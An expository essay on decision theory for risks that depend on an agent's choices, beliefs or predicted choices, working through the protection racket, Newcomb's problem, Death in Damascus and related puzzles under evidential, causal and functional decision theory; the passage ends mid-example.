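# How to decide when the probability of a threat depends on your own choices and beliefs

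## Fixed risks and risks that depend on the agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. Most of the dangers in its textbooks are fixed risks, whose probability is the same whatever the agent does or believes, and whatever anyone predicts the agent will do. For example, carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, so a walker need only weigh the chance of getting soaked without one against the nuisance of carrying it.

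Other risks are dependent, meaning that their probability varies with the agent's act, the agent's policy (a rule such as "never pay a ransom") or how strongly the agent believes that the harm will come. A firm that pays one ransom may attract another demand, and depositors who fear that their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. An agent can still weigh losses by their probabilities, but it has to work out which probabilities to use, and theorists disagree about how.

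### A storm and a protection racket

A driver has parked her car on the street, where a new windshield would cost her $400, and a stranger asks her for $10. Suppose first that the only danger is a storm, which will smash the windshield with probability 0.2 whether or not she pays. Now suppose instead that the stranger runs a protection racket, and his friends will smash the windshield with probability 0.9 if she refuses and 0.05 if she pays. The philosopher James Joyce used the racket example in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. The textbook chapter *Ranking* presents it with the same $10 and $400 but without exact probabilities, so the 0.9 and 0.05 are invented here to allow calculation.

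Decision theorists divide such a story into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the driver's options, paying or refusing. The states are the ways the world may be apart from her act; Briggs (2014), in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, describes them as "up to the world". We might first list two states, windshield smashed and windshield whole. An act and a state together determine an outcome.

| | Smashed | Whole |
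|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$410 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$400 | $0 |

The driver also needs a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility for each outcome, which is a number that measures how much she values it. Money is only a rough measure of utility. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone out late on a cold night who needs exactly $1 for the bus. This person sensibly prefers a sure dollar to a coin flip for $2.02, even though the flip is worth $1.01 on average. For a driver who can afford a windshield, dollars are a good enough measure.

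An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the storm, paying has an expected cost of 0.2 × $410 + 0.8 × $10 = $90, and refusing has an expected cost of 0.2 × $400 = $80. Against the racket, paying has an expected cost of 0.05 × $410 + 0.95 × $10 = $30, and refusing has an expected cost of 0.9 × $400 = $360. So she should refuse in the storm and pay the racketeer. These expected costs are what she would lose per night, on average, if the same night were repeated many times.

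Suppose she skips the arithmetic and reasons that, whether or not the windshield ends up smashed, she saves $10 by refusing. This is an argument from dominance. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some, and refusing leaves her $10 better off than paying in both columns of the table. The argument works for the storm, and she doesn't need to know how likely the storm is. But following the same argument with the racketeer costs her $330 a night on average.

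The table is the same in both stories, so the fault must lie in something the table omits. In the storm, each column has the same probability in both rows, so her expected gain from refusing is 0.2 × $10 + 0.8 × $10 = $10, and it would be $10 with any other pair of probabilities. With the racketeer, the "smashed" column has probability 0.05 in the top row and 0.9 in the bottom row. Refusing still saves her $10, but a driver who argues from dominance overlooks that it also raises the probability of "smashed" by 0.85, an expected loss of 0.85 × $400 = $340.

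Dominance reasoning therefore requires each state to be equally probable given either act. For the windshield, that means P(smashed | pay) = P(smashed | refuse), where the bar reads "given". The statistician Leonard Savage built this condition into his classic 1954 version of expected utility theory. His formula weights each outcome by the agent's credence in the state, without conditioning on the act, and the dominance principle follows from it. Savage saw that this would cause trouble in a case like the racket and, as *Decision Theory* explains, required acts and states to be independent of each other. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz requires the same of any adequate decision table. A smashed windshield can therefore be a state in the storm, where the driver's choice doesn't affect it, but not in the racket, where it partly depends on that choice.

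### What a lower probability is worth

The comparison generalises. Write L for the loss and c for the price of protection. Paying costs c + P(loss | pay) × L, and refusing costs P(loss | refuse) × L, so paying is cheaper exactly when

[P(loss | refuse) − P(loss | pay)] × L > c.

Paying is worthwhile only if the drop in probability times the loss exceeds the price. The driver should pay the racketeer anything up to $340. In the storm, paying doesn't change the probability, so she should pay nothing. The probability of harm doesn't matter by itself. A payment that cuts it from 0.95 to 0.94 is worth only $4, so $10 is too much. An owner who could cut it from 0.03 to zero should pay $10, because that reduction is worth $12, even though her windshield is in far less danger.

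The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who makes the driver's mistake. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. *Decision Theory* assigns utilities to the four outcomes: 18 for passing after studying, 20 for passing without studying, −5 for failing after studying, and −3 for failing without studying. Studying lowers his utility by 2 whether he passes or fails, and passing raises it by 23 whether he studies or not. By the rule above, he should study if doing so raises his chance of passing by more than 2/23, or about nine percentage points.

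The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives the example of a nation deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will match its choice. War has a utility of −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is; peace has a utility of 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming dominates because it is better by 50 in both war and peace. A believer in deterrence answers that the probability of war is only 0.1 if both sides arm and 0.8 if both disarm, which gives arming an expected utility of −10 and disarming one of −30. The believer is right that dominance doesn't settle the choice here, but this is no evidence that deterrence works, because the conclusion depends on the two probabilities. If the chance of war between armed rivals is 0.1, the two sides should be arguing about whether the chance between disarmed rivals is below 0.6, because below that disarming has the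 higher expected utility.

Care often comes by degrees. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker gave the name self-protection to spending that lowers the probability of a loss, as opposed to self-insurance, which lowers its size. If an agent spends e on care, and p(e) is the probability of loss that remains, then the agent should choose e to minimise

p(e)L + e.

Normally each extra dollar spent on care reduces the probability by less than the one before. In that case the best level of spending satisfies −p′(e)L = 1, where p′(e) is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises. At that level, the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

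Suppose the driver can reduce the risk gradually by spending more to park on better streets, and that p(e) = 0.9 × exp(−e/20), so each further dollar removes about 5 percent of the remaining probability. Her total expected cost is lowest when she spends 20 × ln 18, or about $58. This brings the probability down to 0.05 and her total expected cost to about $78, compared with $360 if she spends nothing. She should stop there because spending another $20 would make her safer but reduce her expected loss by less than $13. If even the first dollar would reduce her expected loss by less than a dollar, she should spend nothing. This is true of the storm, because spending doesn't change its probability.

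These calculations all consider a single night in isolation. If paying brings the stranger back next week, the total cost is more than $10, and this complication is central to ransoms.

### Patterns of dependence as states

"Smashed" and "whole" were bad states for the racket because their probabilities differ between the acts. Jeffrey's remedy, published in 1965, was to keep the states but weight each one by the agent's credence in it given the act, instead of the agent's credence in the state alone, as Savage had done. The calculation for the racket already used Jeffrey's weights. When the states do not depend on the acts, the two credences are equal and Jeffrey's formula reduces to Savage's.

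Credence in a state given an act measures how strongly the act is evidence for the state, which can differ from how much the act influences it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but it doesn't affect that toss. Similarly, an act can be a sign of some harm without contributing to it, and an agent who uses Jeffrey's formula may then give something up merely to avoid the sign.

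The more common solution keeps Savage's formula but redefines the states. Each state now specifies whether the windshield breaks given each choice the driver could make. If we ignore the odd possibility that the racketeers smash the cars only of people who pay, there are three states: the windshield breaks whether or not she pays, it stays whole whether or not she pays, or it breaks only if she doesn't pay. The same table now covers the storm as well.

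| | Smashed regardless | Smashed only if I refuse | Whole regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the storm | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Probability in the racket | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Pay | −$410 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$400 | −$400 | $0 |

Nothing the driver does tonight changes which pattern holds, because that depends on the weather or the racketeers' plans. The states now meet Savage's condition, so she can safely look for dominance. In the racket, neither choice dominates, because refusing is $10 better in the outer columns but $390 worse in the middle one. Weighting the columns by their probabilities gives an expected cost of $30 for paying and $360 for refusing, as before. In the storm, the middle column has probability zero, so the argument "smashed or not, I save $10" holds again.

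The philosopher David Lewis called such patterns dependency hypotheses. Each one specifies completely how, if at all, the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. To find the expected utility of an act A, his 1981 formula multiplies the probability P(K) of each pattern K by the utility of doing A when K holds, then adds the results. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) uses the same formula to state causal decision theory (CDT). According to CDT, an agent should choose the act whose effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause.

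Robert Stalnaker proposed another formulation of CDT in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. It weights each outcome by the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to refuse, they would smash the windshield". Kevin Dorst, following Gibbard and Harper, defines a state as causally independent of a choice when it would hold under both of the agent's options or under neither.

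Conditionals like these cause difficulties when chance is involved. If nobody tosses a coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed, and then the probabilities of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" need not add up to one. As Gallow's *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* recounts, Lewis denied that there is always a fact about what would have happened but accepted that there is a fact about what the chances would have been, so he could avoid this difficulty. A racketeer who rolls a die to decide whom to punish then poses no problem, because the pattern is "smashed with a certain chance if I refuse".

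A harder problem is that the probabilities of the patterns are the driver's own credences, which may change while she is deciding. Suppose the racketeer judges drivers in advance and keeps a man with a hammer ready only for those who look likely to pay, because he expects no money from threatening the rest. The driver knows this and knows that he is a good judge of character, so the way she is leaning is evidence about whether he has the man ready. As she becomes sure that she will pay, her credence in "smashed only if I refuse" rises to, say, 0.85. Averting the threat is then worth $340 to her, and paying looks right. If she becomes sure that she will refuse, the same credence falls to 0.01. Averting the threat is then worth $4, and refusing looks right.

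The racketeer made his judgment before she chose, so the patterns are causally independent of her act, as the repair requires. The result still depends on when in her deliberation she does the calculation. The problem would be worse if he reserved the hammer for drivers who looked likely to refuse. Leaning toward either option would then give her a reason to choose the other, and she could not settle on one, as in the puzzle called Death in Damascus.

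Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, holds that an agent must do the CDT calculation using all the available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause. By this standard, a driver who knows she is about to refuse is wrong to keep using the figure of 0.85. But the standard doesn't favor a driver who is sure she will pay over one who is sure she will refuse, or the reverse, because both have taken account of everything they know.

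### Effects, predictions and beliefs

The example of the racketeer who judges character shows that a danger can depend on the agent without depending on the effects of the agent's act. There are three kinds of dependence to distinguish. A danger can depend on the effects of the act, as when the racketeer takes the $10 and calls off his friends. It can depend on a prediction, when somebody forecasts what the agent will do, or what policy the agent follows, and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. It can also depend on the agent's belief, when the agent's credence that the harm will occur changes the chance that it does.

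The main decision theories agree about risks that depend on the effects of an agent's choice, but disagree about risks that depend on predictions of that choice. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast her choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and leaving it empty otherwise. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), such predictions have been correct 99% of the time.

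One can read this as a problem about risk. The danger is an empty box, the loss is $1,000,000, and protection costs the $1,000 the agent leaves behind. Under the windshield rule, she should leave the $1,000 if doing so lowers the probability of an empty box by more than 0.001. That rule holds in all the theories, but they differ on how much leaving the money lowers the probability.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), the modern name for Jeffrey's theory, the right act is the one that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The probability that the opaque box is empty is 0.01 given that the agent takes only that box and 0.99 given that she takes both, a difference of 0.98. Her expected winnings are $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both, so under EDT she should take one.

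A causal decision theorist holds that taking both boxes does not lower the probability that the opaque box is full. The predictor has gone, and the box is either full or empty whatever the agent does. These are the only two possibilities for how the outcome depends on her choice, and in both of them taking the second box adds $1,000. She should therefore take both boxes, whatever credence she has in each possibility and however it shifts as she deliberates.

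Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as an alternative to both. An FDT agent chooses the best output for her decision procedure, counting everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. Their analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows it too, because both compute the same function. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and treat causal dependence as a special case of it. A predictor with a good model of the agent is in effect running the agent's own calculation. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, she must also imagine that the predictor foresaw it, so the drop is again 0.98 and she takes one box.

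EDT and FDT agents can act differently when the correlation has nothing to do with prediction. The smoking lesion problem is set in an imaginary world where a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although some versions of EDT avoid this conclusion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke because the lesion is not a model of anyone's reasoning, so they expect the same chance of cancer whether or not they smoke.

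| | Protection racket | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pay | Take one box | Abstain |
| CDT | Pay | Take both | Smoke |
| FDT | Pay | Take one box | Smoke |

People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, since anyone who leaves with the million could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a predictor could reward any silly method, such as picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But they point out that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not to how she decides it, and that she is free to decide on one box. They also note that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to one box if she could do so before the prediction, but would refuse a similar offer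 to bind herself not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, so she herself treats a predictor differently from a lesion.

A causal decision theorist can accept that last point and keep her theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes the prediction, but irrational to take only one box afterwards. Much of the disagreement is then about whether to evaluate the act or the disposition behind it.

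Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, evaluates the theory an agent uses. In his causal diagram, the agent's decision theory affects the prediction, but the act does not. He asks which theory would leave people with more money on average if a policy-maker could impose one on everybody. He assumes that people have accurate models of their situation and that the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to take one box. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a "both boxes" prediction when people follow CDT instead of EDT. People earn more under CDT if Δ is below the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001, and more under EDT if Δ is above it. This is the windshield rule applied to choosing a theory instead of an act.

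Sjölander's analysis also shows that a predictor can be 99% accurate even when Δ is zero. A predictor who relies on age and education might have an excellent record with people as they are, yet fail to notice if someone persuaded them to adopt a different decision theory. A predictor who reads signs of the reasoning itself, such as eye movements or neural activity, would detect the change.

The prediction can also be about something the agent will do only after the danger has passed. In a problem from Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent considers death as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent would see nothing to gain by paying, and an EDT agent would already know she was safe and see paying only as bad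 news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, says so truthfully, and gets the lift. If the driver is equally good at recognising honest promises, being disposed to pay lowers the probability of death from 0.99 to 0.01, although the act of paying does not itself change that probability.

Such cases make FDT attractive, but it is less fully developed than its rivals. An FDT agent has to imagine that a fixed mathematical function gives a different output from the one it does give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such an impossibility, and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*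 to explain why the theory has had trouble gaining acceptance among academic philosophers and why he thinks it is wrong.

The last way a risk can depend on the agent is through her beliefs. Suppose the racketeers pick on drivers who look frightened. They leave the car alone if the driver is confident about her windshield, but a driver who expects the worst looks afraid. Her credence changes the chance she is trying to estimate, even though she has not paid or refused and nobody has predicted whether she will. She cannot simply find out the probability and then believe it, because believing it may make it false. She can instead look for a fixed point, a probability that remains correct once its own influence on the event is taken into account. For example, if a driver with credence p faces a chance of 0.1 + 0.6p, then a driver who is 90% sure of trouble faces a chance of 0.64, and one who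 has no fear at all faces a chance of 0.1. The credence and the chance agree only at 0.25.

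## Death in Damascus: a danger that follows the choice

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper used an old story to show a difficulty for causal decision theory, which they were then helping to found. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow, so the man rides to Aleppo overnight. The next day Death knocks on his door there and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham told a version in 1933, and Armendt traces other versions back to the ninth century in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019).

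Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book. Weeks ahead, he writes down a city based on highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if he is in that city on the appointed day. Yudkowsky and Soares make the predictions perfect and assign dollar values to the outcomes. Their traveler values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000 because most people would rather spend their last night with loved ones than traveling by camel.

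| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Neither act dominates the other. The states meet Savage's condition, because Death made his entry long ago and the traveler can't change it now. But Death is always where she goes, so she will never get either of the two large sums in the table.

### Why the better city keeps changing

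Let p be the traveler's credence that she will stay. Death predicts perfectly, so p is also her credence that he will be in Damascus. A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed when comparing acts, so staying is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000, and fleeing is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

| Credence in staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $100,000 | $899,000 | Flee |
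| 0.6 | $400,000 | $599,000 | Flee |
| 0.4 | $600,000 | $399,000 | Stay |
| 0.1 | $900,000 | $99,000 | Stay |

Suppose she starts 90% sure that she will stay. She is then 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, and fleeing looks better by $799,000. She knows that she acts on such comparisons, so she now expects to flee. But if she is going to flee, Death has probably written down Aleppo, and staying looks better. Once she expects to stay, fleeing looks better again.

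The two acts look equally good only where

(1 − p) × 1,000,000 = p × 1,000,000 − 1,000,

which gives 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. The balance point lies slightly above one half because of the cost of the trip. Before the journey seems worth $1,000, she has to think Death a little more likely to be in Damascus than in Aleppo.

This can happen even if Death predicts only slightly better than a coin toss. If he predicts the traveler's choice correctly with probability a, whichever city she chooses, then when she is sure she will stay, her credence that he is in Damascus is a. Fleeing then looks better to her whenever a is above 0.5005.

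Neither city is a ratifiable choice, in Richard Jeffrey's term. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure of doing it. In Death in Damascus, becoming sure of going to one city gives the agent a reason to go to the other. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, is ratifiable for a CDT agent. Once she is sure she will take both, she concludes that the opaque box is empty, but taking both still gets her $1,000.

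### Deliberating to a standstill

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a model of deliberation in which the agent treats her own leanings as evidence. She calculates the expected utility of each act, raises her credence that she will do the one that looks better, revises her credences about the world to match, and calculates again. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the rule as an equation in which the credence in an act changes at a rate proportional to its advantage over the alternative. For the traveler this means

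dp/dt = k × (1,001,000 − 2,000,000p),

where k is a positive constant that sets the speed. The right-hand side is negative above 0.5005 and positive below it, so p moves toward the balance point from either side and stops there.

If the traveler becomes certain, at each round of thought, of whichever act then looks better, she will keep changing her mind about which city to choose until Death arrives. She avoids this if each round takes her only half of the remaining way to the balance point. Her credence in staying then runs 0.9, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and so on.

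Armendt, like Joyce, wants her to go through all this before acting so that her choice rests on everything relevant that she believes. Which way she is leaning is relevant to where Death is. At the balance point she has used all the information her own deliberation can give her.

She still has to spend the night somewhere, and defenders of the model disagree about what it implies for action. Soares and Levinstein (2017) compare two of these defenders' views in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Joyce holds that she may do either act, or let a coin of any bias decide. Frank Arntzenius holds that CDT settles only what she should believe at the end of deliberation, not which acts are rational. Soares and Levinstein suppose that she uses a mental coin that matches her credences, so she stays with probability 0.5005. They argue that someone who often faced such problems and stayed 90% of the time would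 be wrong to keep believing she had a 50.05% chance of staying.

### The case for staying

An EDT agent has no such trouble. Given either choice, Death is in the city she chooses, so she ends with nothing if she stays and loses $1,000 if she flees to Aleppo. She therefore stays. An FDT agent stays too, because when she imagines fleeing, she also imagines that Death wrote "Aleppo".

A CDT agent who follows the mental coin flees 49.95% of the time and so wastes about $500 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares think her mistake is in the alternatives she imagines. She believes Death will meet her wherever she goes, but compares her acts as if his location did not depend on her choice.

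Gibbard and Harper answer that the traveler is bound to regret whatever she does. If she stays and Death comes, she would have lived by fleeing, because Death was in Damascus. An FDT agent denies this, saying that if she had fled, the book would have read differently. The case alone isn't enough to settle who is right. The traveler dies under every theory, and without the cost of the trip the theories would not disagree about what she may do. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, points out that in that version an EDT agent is indifferent between the cities, as is a CDT agent who has deliberated to the balance point.

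Some philosophers have tried to bring EDT and CDT together by giving the EDT agent more self-knowledge. Ellery Eells argued that a common cause can influence an act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows these fully learns nothing more about the cause from the act. Simon Huttegger built this idea into Skyrms's model by letting the correlation between act and state fade as the agent deliberates. His EDT agent ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem however the correlation fades. Khan finds that the method works less neatly in Damascus, where the outcome depends on exactly how the correlation fades. Getting the EDT agent to agree with Joyce's agent there requires further assumptions that Khan considers questionable.

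### A benefactor in place of Death

An option can also become more attractive as the agent grows more confident that she will choose it. Suppose a benefactor who predicts as well as Death does waits in whichever city he expects the traveler to choose. He carries $1,000 if that city is Damascus and $100 if it is Aleppo, and this time the trip is free. For a CDT agent with credence p that she will stay in Damascus, Damascus is worth p × $1,000 and Aleppo is worth (1 − p) × $100. The two are equal when 1,000p = 100 − 100p, or p = 1/11.

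Now suppose she starts with a credence of only 0.05 in staying, perhaps because she has always gone to Aleppo at this time of year. Aleppo is worth $95 to her and Damascus $50, so she leans further toward Aleppo, which makes Aleppo look better still. She ends up certain that she will go and collects $100, while people who stay collect $1,000. Skyrms's model doesn't help, because under it she moves away from the balance point. Ratifiability doesn't help either, because both acts are ratifiable. A traveler who starts at 0.10 ends up with $900 more than one who starts at 0.08, though they want the same things and know the same facts about the benefactor. EDT and FDT agents both stay, whatever they expected to do at first.

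Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, call the feature of CDT that produces both results Decision Dependence. A theory implies Decision Dependence if, in some cases, what a person subjectively ought to do at a certain time depends on what she believes she will do at that time. What she subjectively ought to do is what she ought to do in light of her beliefs, however mistaken. For example, a hungry party guest subjectively ought to eat a delicious hors d'oeuvre that, unknown to anyone, carries botulism.

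Decision Dependence is awkward for anyone who wants advice. If the traveler asks a causal decision theorist which city to choose, he must first ask her which city she expects to choose, which is what she wanted him to help her decide. He can reply that all subjective advice depends on beliefs, and that a traveler who is sure she is going to Aleppo is right to think that the benefactor is there with $100 and that nobody is waiting in Damascus. But she can make her belief about her own choice true or false by deciding, which she can't do with her belief about the hors d'oeuvre. Decision Dependence leaves her unsettled in Death's case but costs her at most the price of a camel ride, whereas in the benefactor's case it lets her settle happily on the worse outcome.

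### A coin that Death cannot predict

Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" adds a third option. A merchant offers to sell the traveler a truly random coin for, say, $1. If she buys it, she will let the toss decide whether she stays or flees. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin but not how it lands, so he will be in the wrong city half the time, which raises her chance of survival from zero to one half.

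A CDT agent turns the offer down. The toss gives her an even chance of each city, so before the fee she values it at the average of the values she assigns to staying and fleeing. Those two values always add up to $999,000, so their average is $499,500. Whatever her credences, at least one city is worth at least $499,500 to her, while the coin is worth only $499,499 after the fee. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* reproduces Ahmed's proof, which values survival at 10 units and reaches the same conclusion for any fee above zero. EDT and FDT agents expect $0 from staying, so they would pay far more than a dollar for the coin.

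This is much more damaging to CDT than a wasted camel ride. The CDT agent knows she will die if she doesn't buy the coin, yet she won't spend a dollar on an even chance of survival, which is worth a million dollars to her.

Schwarz defends her in a blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*. He argues that a CDT agent cannot rationally settle on either city, so she ends up undecided and something other than deliberation has to break the tie. To her, that tie-breaker looks as random as the coin. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how her indecision ends but not how the coin lands. Schwarz also works out the average results for the other combinations of what Death can foresee, with death worth 0, survival 10 and a fee of d, leaving out the cost of travel.

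| Can Death foresee how indecision ends? | Can Death foresee the coin? | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 5 − d |
| No | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 5 − d |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The CDT agent does better in the top two rows, and the EDT agent does better only in Ahmed's row. The table shows that Ahmed's argument depends heavily on Death having an odd combination of powers, but he needs only one such case for a counterexample.

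Schwarz therefore questions whether CDT really implies indecision in the third row. An undecided traveler is certain to die if Death can foresee how her indecision will end. Going to either city or tossing the coin would then seem to give her an even chance of survival, so indecision is unstable. Settling on either city is also unstable, because once she is sure she will go there, she expects Death to be there too. If she is sure that she will toss the coin, she thinks that Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo saves the fee. Every state is therefore unstable, though deciding to toss the coin has the highest expected utility.

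He tries to make this less embarrassing by raising the fee to the loss of the traveler's arms. If she is confident that she will toss the coin, she must think that going straight to Aleppo would give her the same chance of living and let her keep her arms. He thinks people favor the coin because they see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be. The example does weaken the intuition, but mostly because the fee is so large. When the fee is a dollar, people who toss the coin still live half the time, while people who refuse it still die.

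Lu asks how Death could have such powers. If Death can predict every movement of a human mind, it is unclear why he could not also predict a coin toss, and Lu argues that the story is incomplete without an explanation. After considering several explanations, Lu concludes that the intuition in favor of the coin is mistaken and suggests that a causal decision theorist may simply accept the refusal.

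### When indecision is punished

Randomising was a popular answer to Death in Damascus long before Ahmed introduced his merchant. Harper proposed in 1986 that the man should toss a coin, because an even mixture of the two acts is ratifiable in the version where travel is free. In 1985, Paul Weirich had already described a version in which, if the man lets chance decide, Death finds out, abandons his schedule and goes to wherever the man is. Armendt cautions that anyone who solves a decision problem by giving the agent an extra option has solved a different problem.

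Weirich's Death punishes coin tosses, while the Death in Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* punishes indecision. He predicts straightforward decisions with only 60% accuracy but always foresees how indecision will end, so a traveler who simply picks a city has a 40% chance of living and one who remains undecided has none. To rule out the reply that indecision is only a set of credences, with no outcome for Death to foresee, Schwarz adds Death's sister, who immediately kills any traveler who finishes deliberating without being sure what they will do.

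Neither city is a ratifiable choice for the traveler, even though it seems obvious that she should pick one and that it doesn't matter which. Whichever she picks, she will think that the other would have given her a 60% chance of surviving. Skyrms's proof that every problem has an equilibrium relies on valuing a state of indecision at the weighted average of the values of the acts it might lead to. This average ignores any penalty for being undecided, and if the penalty is counted, there may be no equilibrium.

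Schwarz is unsure what to say about such cases. One could hold that every option is irrational and the traveler faces a genuine dilemma, that decision theory has no answer, or that it is indeterminate which acts are permitted. One could also look for a further rule to choose among unstable options. Dmitri Gallow, replying in the comments, thinks the problem lies in how the theory treats indecision. If being undecided counts as an option, he argues, the model still has an equilibrium, in which the traveler gives credence 1/2 to each city and none to being undecided. But a traveler in that equilibrium is undecided, so the theory both requires and forbids indecision. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but thinks that any theory that allows deliberation to end in it has to take into account what the traveler loses by it.

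Allowing an unratifiable act here makes it tempting to allow one in other cases. In another of Schwarz's examples, the god Dionysos has predicted whether the agent will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be in the predicted city to draw her into a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a deadly gas in the other two cities. Whatever he predicted, another god waits in Homs to torture her.

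| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable choice. If she is sure that she will go there, she thinks that the gas is on its way to the other cities and that torture is the lesser evil. But going there seems mad, because people who choose Aleppo or Damascus usually lose only 1. Schwarz can imagine defending Homs as he defends taking both boxes, by saying that the gods have left rational people with bad options, but he doesn't commit himself to that defense.

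Gallow would judge an act by how much the agent will think it improves on the alternatives once she has chosen it. If she goes to Homs, she will think herself 5 units better off than elsewhere. If she goes to Aleppo, she will think herself 9 units better off than in Homs and only 1 unit worse off than in Damascus. So, on his view, she should choose Aleppo or Damascus. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, she would think herself 10 units better off for going to Homs, and he would recommend going there.

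### The psychopath button

In 2007 Andy Egan published several cases in which one of the options is safe. In the best-known case, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would rather live with them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Most people think he should not press it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and that refraining is worth 0. He thinks that 95% of people who press are psychopaths, compared with 5% of people who refrain. An EDT agent refrains, because pressing has an expected utility of 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85. A CDT agent who is sure that he will refrain thinks he is probably not a psychopath, so pressing seems to be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, and he becomes inclined to press. As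 he becomes more confident that he will press, he also becomes more confident that he is a psychopath. Pressing and refraining look equally good to him when his credence that he is a psychopath reaches 0.1, which happens when his credence that he will press is 1/18, or about 0.056.

Egan concludes that CDT is false because it recommends an act that the agent confidently expects to make things worse. Armendt responds to a similar case, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. She is a good shot, but she knows that most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. At first she is confident that she won't shoot, and therefore that she would hit if she did, so CDT favors shooting. But once she intends to shoot, she expects to miss, so CDT favors not shooting. Armendt thinks Egan takes advice that was right for Mary's earlier beliefs and applies it after those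 beliefs have changed.

This answers the objection that the CDT agent acts on outdated beliefs, but it doesn't explain why pressing the button seems flatly wrong. At Paul's balance point both acts are worth 0 to him, and on Joyce's view he may do either. Someone who shares Egan's intuition wants a theory that forbids Paul to press.

Solomon suggests that the intuition is really about risk. He starts with a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has put $100 in box B if he predicted that she would take A, and $100 in box A if he predicted B. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. A CDT agent therefore never takes the envelope, even though people who choose a box usually find it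 empty.

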